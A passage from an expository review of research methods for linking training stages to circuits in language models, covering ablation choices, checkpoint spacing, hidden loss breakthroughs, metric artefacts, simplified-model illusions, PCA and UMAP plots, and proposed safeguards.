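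A control also cannot correct for an unsuitable ablation. When Bayat Makou and colleagues replaced the removed signals with zeros in the three larger Pythia models, circuits that performed well under another method fell close to chance. Xu likewise warns that setting outputs to zero may exaggerate a head's importance. Running a second kind of ablation roughly doubles the compute, and both could still disturb the model in unrealistic ways.

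### Testing inside the window

Xu's results are a reason to ablate heads at every checkpoint instead of inferring their function from a pattern. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) did this for 16 heads in OLMo-2 1B that find earlier occurrences of the current token. At the first checkpoint, after 10,000 steps, the model's margin for the correct label was slightly positive (+0.11) on prompts where a label recurred. Ablating the heads lowered it to −1.96, so they already mattered at that point.

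Such tests need compute in proportion to the number of checkpoints, and more if researchers also search for new heads at each one to catch those that later drop out. Even a complete series of ablations cannot show whether the heads' formation caused the stage.

Saving checkpoints more often reduces the coincidental matches that wide intervals produce. If the first example had 140 intervals instead of 14, and the bump still fit inside one, chance matches would fall from nine to about one. In 16-bit precision, the weights of a billion-parameter model take about two gigabytes, so 1,000 checkpoints would take about two terabytes. Once a run is finished, researchers have to use the existing checkpoints or train again.

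Even closely spaced checkpoints may not show which change came first. *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint* (2026) followed previous-token heads in Pythia models with 160 million and 410 million parameters as the heads formed, from about 1 to 4 billion tokens. It tested a preregistered prediction that the weights would reveal the previous-token head before it formed. The prediction failed because the characteristic pattern in the weights appeared together with the behaviour. The paper concludes that observation cannot show which came first within this window, and that researchers need to intervene to find out whether the pattern is necessary.

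### New runs, new tasks and failed matches

A chance match is unlikely to recur in new runs. If the bump and the head's steepest change fall in random intervals in each run, the probability that they coincide in three runs out of three is (1/14)³, or about 1 in 2,700. Because a circuit often forms in different heads under different seeds, researchers have to reuse the rule for selecting heads, not the list of head numbers. As with the Pythia training maps, new runs help only if the timing varies between them.

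Small models take little compute to retrain. Howe examined when induction emerged in 80 runs and tested a prediction range, fixed beforehand, at a learning rate that the earlier runs had not included. Retraining a billion-parameter model takes so much compute that *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* relied on a single run of each model.

Testing on a second task can show whether a result depends on the choice of task. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that, in a copying task, circuits found with rare tokens worked better on common tokens than circuits found with common tokens worked on rare ones. The difference was 5 to 20 percentage points and appeared in all five Pythia models. In subject-verb agreement, it was reversed in four of the five. Had they published only the copying results, the pattern would have looked general. Building a second task takes work, especially to match the difficulty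 and the tokens, and a result that holds on two tasks may still not hold on a third.

When papers publish their failures, readers can see how many attempts came before a success. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* also tested Pythia-1.4B at six checkpoints and reports chance performance at all of them, so the runs could not be used to determine the order in which the circuit's parts formed. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) lists every preregistered prediction with its outcome. Howe reports that two versions of the language designed to cause false alarms failed. The model could not learn one of them, and induction did not form within the training budget on the other.

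Such reports take time to write and make a paper's record look less impressive. They also depend on researchers keeping track of what they tried, because nobody else can count the analyses they ran on public checkpoints and then dropped.

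## Idealised evidence from averages, simple models and diagrams

Evidence can mislead even when researchers report everything they tried. To describe training, they have to average over tokens, choose a score, simplify a model or draw a picture. Each of these leaves something out and can make training look smoother, more abrupt or more orderly than it was. As earlier sections described, an average over seeds can hide a jump that every run makes, and the Bayesian theory of stages describes an ideal learner.

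### Sudden changes inside a smooth loss curve

Suppose one token in a thousand depends on a rule, and learning the rule suddenly cuts the loss on those tokens from 5 nats to 1. The average loss falls by only 0.004 nats, too little to notice on a plot. If a model learns many such rules at different times, the small drops add up to a smooth decline.

Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, looked for the separate drops. One token may depend on several rules, so they split the loss by the direction in which the weights moved as well as by token. For a token x and a direction b, the part of the loss change between two checkpoints that belongs to b is roughly

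(slope of the loss on x along b) × (distance the weights moved along b)

They added a correction for curvature and summed these amounts over training to get one curve for each token and direction. They chose the directions in which the loss curved most steeply at successive checkpoints. An automatic method then grouped tokens with similar curves.

They tested this on a network with nine million parameters that learned to add three-digit numbers. In 347 + 185, the units carry 1, so the tens add up to 4 + 8 + 1 = 13 and the tens digit of the answer is 3. Grouping the tokens by their ordinary loss curves largely separated the digit positions but not the carries. At most 51% of the tokens in any group needed a carry, which is about the share among all hundreds digits if the numbers are random. When they used a separate curve for each direction, 97% of the tokens in one group needed a carry.

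In 35.5% of the groups found this way, the estimated break came after step 1,000, when the average loss had levelled off. None of the groups based on ordinary token losses alone had such a late break. Random directions gave late breaks in only 3.1% of groups, although carries made up 90% of one of those groups.

The 35.5% figure is better evidence of late changes than of sudden ones. Kangaslahti and colleagues dated breaks with the formula from the BERT study, which picks the point of greatest acceleration. Even a smooth curve has such a point, and they did not require a minimum size. A sudden change along one direction may also coincide with an opposite change along another, so the model's prediction for that token hardly changes. Before grouping the tokens, they also removed those whose loss rose along the direction in question, on average 47% of tokens.

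Similar patterns appeared in a 40-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. Of the 26 directions that lowered the average loss, 22 had at least one group of cases that a simple pattern of parts of speech could describe. In one group, the model had to predict "to" or "from" after the first clause of a sentence. The group's loss along one direction changed suddenly, while its total loss changed smoothly.

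### Scores that turn a slope into a jump

Some scores do the opposite and make gradual improvement look abrupt. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and a model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others. Under exact-match scoring, the answer counts as correct only if all ten tokens are right, so accuracy is p¹⁰.

| Accuracy per token | Exact-match accuracy | Expected wrong tokens |
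|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.001 | 5 |
| 0.80 | 0.11 | 2 |
| 0.85 | 0.20 | 1.5 |
| 0.90 | 0.35 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.5 |

As per-token accuracy rises from 0.80 to 0.95, the number of wrong tokens falls steadily while exact-match accuracy rises more than fivefold. At a per-token accuracy of 0.50, a test with 100 questions would most likely show no correct answers, and the model would seem to lack the ability entirely.

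Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), used this reasoning to explain abilities that seem to appear suddenly as models get larger. When they scored GPT-3 models on arithmetic by the number of wrong tokens, performance improved smoothly instead of jumping. With more test questions, even the smallest models did better than chance on exact match. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, over 92% of the claimed sudden abilities appeared under two scores, exact match and multiple choice. Multiple-choice scoring has a threshold too. With two options, raising the probability of the correct one from 49% to 51% changes the score from 0 to 1, while the squared error falls only from 0.26 to 0.24.

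These results concern model size, but the same arithmetic applies to training time. *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (2022) reports that models learned tasks gradually during training even when performance jumped between model sizes, though scores varied widely from checkpoint to checkpoint.

The main danger in matching stages to circuits is a false delay between a circuit forming and the ability appearing. Exact-match accuracy on ten tokens reaches 50% only when accuracy per token reaches 93%, so a circuit that grows in step with accuracy per token will seem to form well before the ability. The delay in grokking is not an artefact of this kind, because the test loss, a continuous measure, also stays high while the circuit forms.

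Schaeffer and colleagues assume that the loss per token falls smoothly. Their argument therefore does not cover cases where that loss drops abruptly, as it did when induction heads formed in small networks. It also does not rule out abrupt changes inside a model whose outputs improve gradually. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, concludes that continuous measures smooth out some jumps but that others persist, both in internal reorganisations and in how models trained from different seeds fall into separate groups. Quanta Magazine also reported that other scientists did not think the 2023 paper had fully ruled out emergence, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness as contested.

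### Simplified models on unfamiliar input

Researchers often study an attention head by reducing its keys and queries to a few dimensions and checking that the model still gives the same answers. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2023) tested whether the simplified model also behaves like the original on unfamiliar input.

Two-layer transformers were trained on sequences with 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep. To close a bracket correctly, the model must find the most recent bracket still open. The first layer computed the nesting depth, and the second used it to attend to that open bracket.

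With the second layer's keys and queries reduced to four dimensions, the model made almost the same predictions as the original on familiar arrangements of brackets. On unfamiliar arrangements, the simplified model often gave different answers from the original, which was almost always right. An eight-dimensional version failed at depths of 11 and 12, where the original often succeeded.

In another simplification, Friedman and colleagues made the head put all its attention on its top-scoring position. This version matched the original on unfamiliar arrangements but did slightly better on deeper nesting. Anyone relying on it would have made the opposite error and overestimated how well the real model generalises.

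The first simplification keeps the directions in which the keys and queries vary most across a sample of text, which may not be the directions that matter most. Here they captured coarse properties, such as whether the depth was odd or even, which were enough for familiar sequences. In a simpler example from *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), a network reduced to two such directions still identified an easy feature perfectly, but it did no better than chance on a hard feature with fewer than four.

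The problem also affected what was probably an induction head, in a model trained on Java code. When they reduced this head to 16 dimensions, the model's predictions for repeated words matched the original's 75% of the time in Java but only 61% in one of the unfamiliar programming languages. (These figures cover only words that the original predicted correctly.)

A simplification can also hide a stage of training. The bracket models learned familiar arrangements early and unfamiliar ones later. A researcher who followed only a low-dimensional version of the second layer, tested on familiar sequences, could miss the later improvement.

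### A grammar with known statistics

Researchers can also simplify the training data. With an artificial language, they can calculate the best possible loss for a model that uses only some of the rules, which no one can do for English. *Stagewise and Interpretable Emergence of Inside-Outside Computation in Transformer-based Language Models* (Parley, 2026) makes this calculation for a random grammar with three levels of rules and eight symbols at each level. Each symbol expands into two or three symbols on the level below, so a sentence has between 8 and 27 tokens. The network receives none of the hidden symbols and has to predict the last token from the ones before it.

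The same tokens can fit more than one structure. The last three may come from a single three-symbol rule, or the last two may come from a two-symbol rule while the third from last belongs to another part of the sentence. Each reading leaves about two candidates for the final token. A network that knows the three belong together can reach a loss of ln 2, or 0.69 nats. A network that sees only the last few tokens cannot tell the readings apart, and its best loss is about

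ln 2 + (1 − ¼) ln 2 = 1.21 nats

The ¼ allows for candidates that fit both readings.

In training, the loss on sentences built entirely from three-symbol rules levelled off near 1.21 nats and then near 0.69. It then fell to two lower values, which match the best predictions for a model that knows two levels of rules and then all three. Parley made these predictions with the inside-outside algorithm. Its inside pass works upwards from the tokens to calculate how likely each hidden symbol is to have produced each stretch of the sentence. The outside pass works back down and uses the rest of the sentence to rule out false readings.

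Parley then trained simple classifiers to decode three hidden symbols from the network's activations, using one checkpoint per stage. Each symbol became decodable at the stage whose loss could not be reached without it. The match in timing is unusually strong because the predicted plateaus come from the grammar, independently of the classifiers. The stages also appear in a continuous measure, so the choice of score cannot explain them. But Parley did not remove any of the symbols to check whether the network used them.

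The study also shows that testing only sentences with the same tree shape would have suggested the wrong circuit for sentences with varied shapes. When every sentence had the same shape, a three-layer network handled one level of rules per layer. With varied shapes, three-layer networks never reached the best possible loss, even when they were wider and trained for a long time. Networks with 6 and 12 layers did reach it, but their layers worked differently. The most abstract hidden symbol became readable around the middle layer, and the later layers refined the prediction.

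Parley notes that large language models also seem to build abstract representations in their middle layers, but does not test the comparison. All the experiments used one random grammar, and the networks learned to predict only the last token of each sentence.

### Smooth curves from a random walk

Papers on training often include a plot of the path that a model's weights take. The weights have millions of dimensions, so researchers use principal component analysis (PCA) to reduce them, usually to two. The first is the direction in which the checkpoints differ most, and the second is the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variation. Readers can easily mistake a bend in the plotted path for the start of a new stage.

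Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, calculated what the plot looks like when there are no stages. In a random walk, every step has a random direction. In a space with very many dimensions, nearly all pairs of steps are close to perpendicular, so the distance between two points depends almost entirely on the number of steps between them. Every long walk therefore has nearly the same shape. For a walk of n steps, they proved that

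share of variance on component k = 6 / (π²k²)

position on component k at step t ∝ cos(πkt/n)

The first component accounts for 61% of the variance and the second for 15%, so a two-dimensional plot seems to capture most of what happened. These are the positions, scaled to run from −1 to 1:

| Share of the walk completed | First component | Second component |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 |
| 25% | 0.71 | 0 |
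| 50% | 0 | −1 |
| 75% | −0.71 | 0 |
| 100% | −1 | 1 |

The points lie on a parabola because cos 2θ = 2cos²θ − 1. The path seems to turn back halfway, although nothing happened then. Plotting higher components adds more turns. If the steps shrink over time, as they often do in training, the turn comes earlier.

Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein then trained ResNet-50, an image classifier with about 25 million weights. In the middle of training, the path of its weights looked almost identical to a random walk, except that more of the variance lay on the first component, which suggests a steady drift. A smooth curve with a turn is therefore weak evidence of a stage, though the resemblance does not show that training is random. The formulas do not apply exactly to the turn in Olsson and colleagues' plot, which shows predictions instead of weights.

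### Pictures of a developing model

UMAP, another method for drawing data in two dimensions, is designed to keep near neighbours together. In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) applied it to the small two-layer model whose training Hoogland and colleagues had divided into five stages. They described each token in its context by 16 numbers, one per attention head. A negative number means that changes to the head's weights that raise the overall loss also tend to make the token less likely, so the head probably helps to predict it. A positive number suggests that the head makes the token harder to predict.

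At the end of training, the points form a long, thin body that the researchers call a rainbow serpent, with tokens of the same type in coloured stripes. Between steps 9,000 and 17,500, the body thickens as tokens that complete a repeated pattern separate from the rest. Spaces that follow other spaces also form a "spacing fin" that grows out of the body.

The picture is most reliable for showing which tokens are neighbours. The broad layout was similar in all four seeds, and the cluster that became the fin remained separate when Wang and colleagues changed UMAP's main setting. They also found the fin in the original data by averaging separately over tokens with different numbers of preceding spaces. This is a good reason to look for a circuit that counts spaces, but they have not yet found one.

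Distances, thickness and density in the picture mean much less. UMAP distorts large distances and spreads points out evenly even when the data are clumped. One direction accounts for 95% of the variance at the end of training, so the coloured stripes across the body reflect at most the remaining 5%. The large change in thickness corresponds to a rise from 2.3% to 6.4% in one direction's share of the variance among the induction tokens. Such small differences may still matter, as the bracket models showed, but their size in the picture doesn't indicate how important they are.

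The pictures also cannot show when the change happened, because the main sequence covers only four checkpoints, all at boundaries between known stages. Even a gradual change would look like a series of steps. Other measures do not settle the date either, because the heads' attention patterns changed well after their weights began to fit together.

Wang and colleagues borrow the term "body plan" from embryology, which has its own history of idealised pictures. Ernst Haeckel, a nineteenth-century German biologist, drew the embryos of different vertebrates as nearly identical at an early stage, and AAAS (1997), the publisher of *Science*, described how English-language textbooks kept reproducing the drawings. Richardson, Hanken and colleagues (1997) compared the drawings with real embryos in *There is no highly conserved embryonic stage in the vertebrates*. Oxford University Press' *Development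 and Evolution* agrees that the drawings hid important differences, but maintains that the comparison did not dispute that a shared stage exists, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's title. Some biologists still expect a stage of greatest similarity, an idea Brauckmann (2012) calls the developmental hourglass model. The National Center for Science Education, in *Michael Richardson's photographs*, rejects the creationist claim that the findings count against common ancestry. An idealised picture can exaggerate a similarity that is partly real, and correcting the picture does not refute the theory it illustrated.

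### Safeguards against idealisation

The simplest precaution is to publish the raw curves beside the average. For a loss curve, researchers can show the spread across tokens and plot separate curves for groups chosen in advance, such as digits with and without a carry. Splitting the loss by direction can reveal more but is harder to scale up. Kangaslahti and colleagues say the main obstacles in larger models are the curvature calculation and the need for frequent checkpoints.

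Scoring the same answers in several ways takes almost no extra compute. If exact-match accuracy jumps while the probability of each correct token climbs steadily, researchers should compare the circuit's growth with the probabilities. They should also report the number of test questions, since a model with low accuracy may score zero on a short test.

To test whether a sharp turn in a PCA plot marks a stage, researchers can simulate random walks with the same number of checkpoints and the same step lengths as the real run, then plot them in the same way. They can also shuffle the order of the run's own steps, which keeps the total movement but destroys any stages. If a turn is just as sharp in the shuffled versions, it is not evidence of a stage. Distances in UMAP plots are unreliable, so any pattern in them should also appear in the original data and under other UMAP settings.

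Researchers need to test a simplified model on input that differs from the sample used to build it. To use it at several checkpoints, they also have to compare it with the original at each one.

Before applying a toy result to a larger model, researchers should write down a prediction that could fail, as Howe did for induction. For the inside-outside study, one prediction might be that a language model's middle layers begin to represent the outer structure of a sentence at the same time as its loss falls on words that depend on that structure. Removing the representation should then raise the loss on those words more than on others. This would be easiest to test first on code, because a parser can supply the correct structure.
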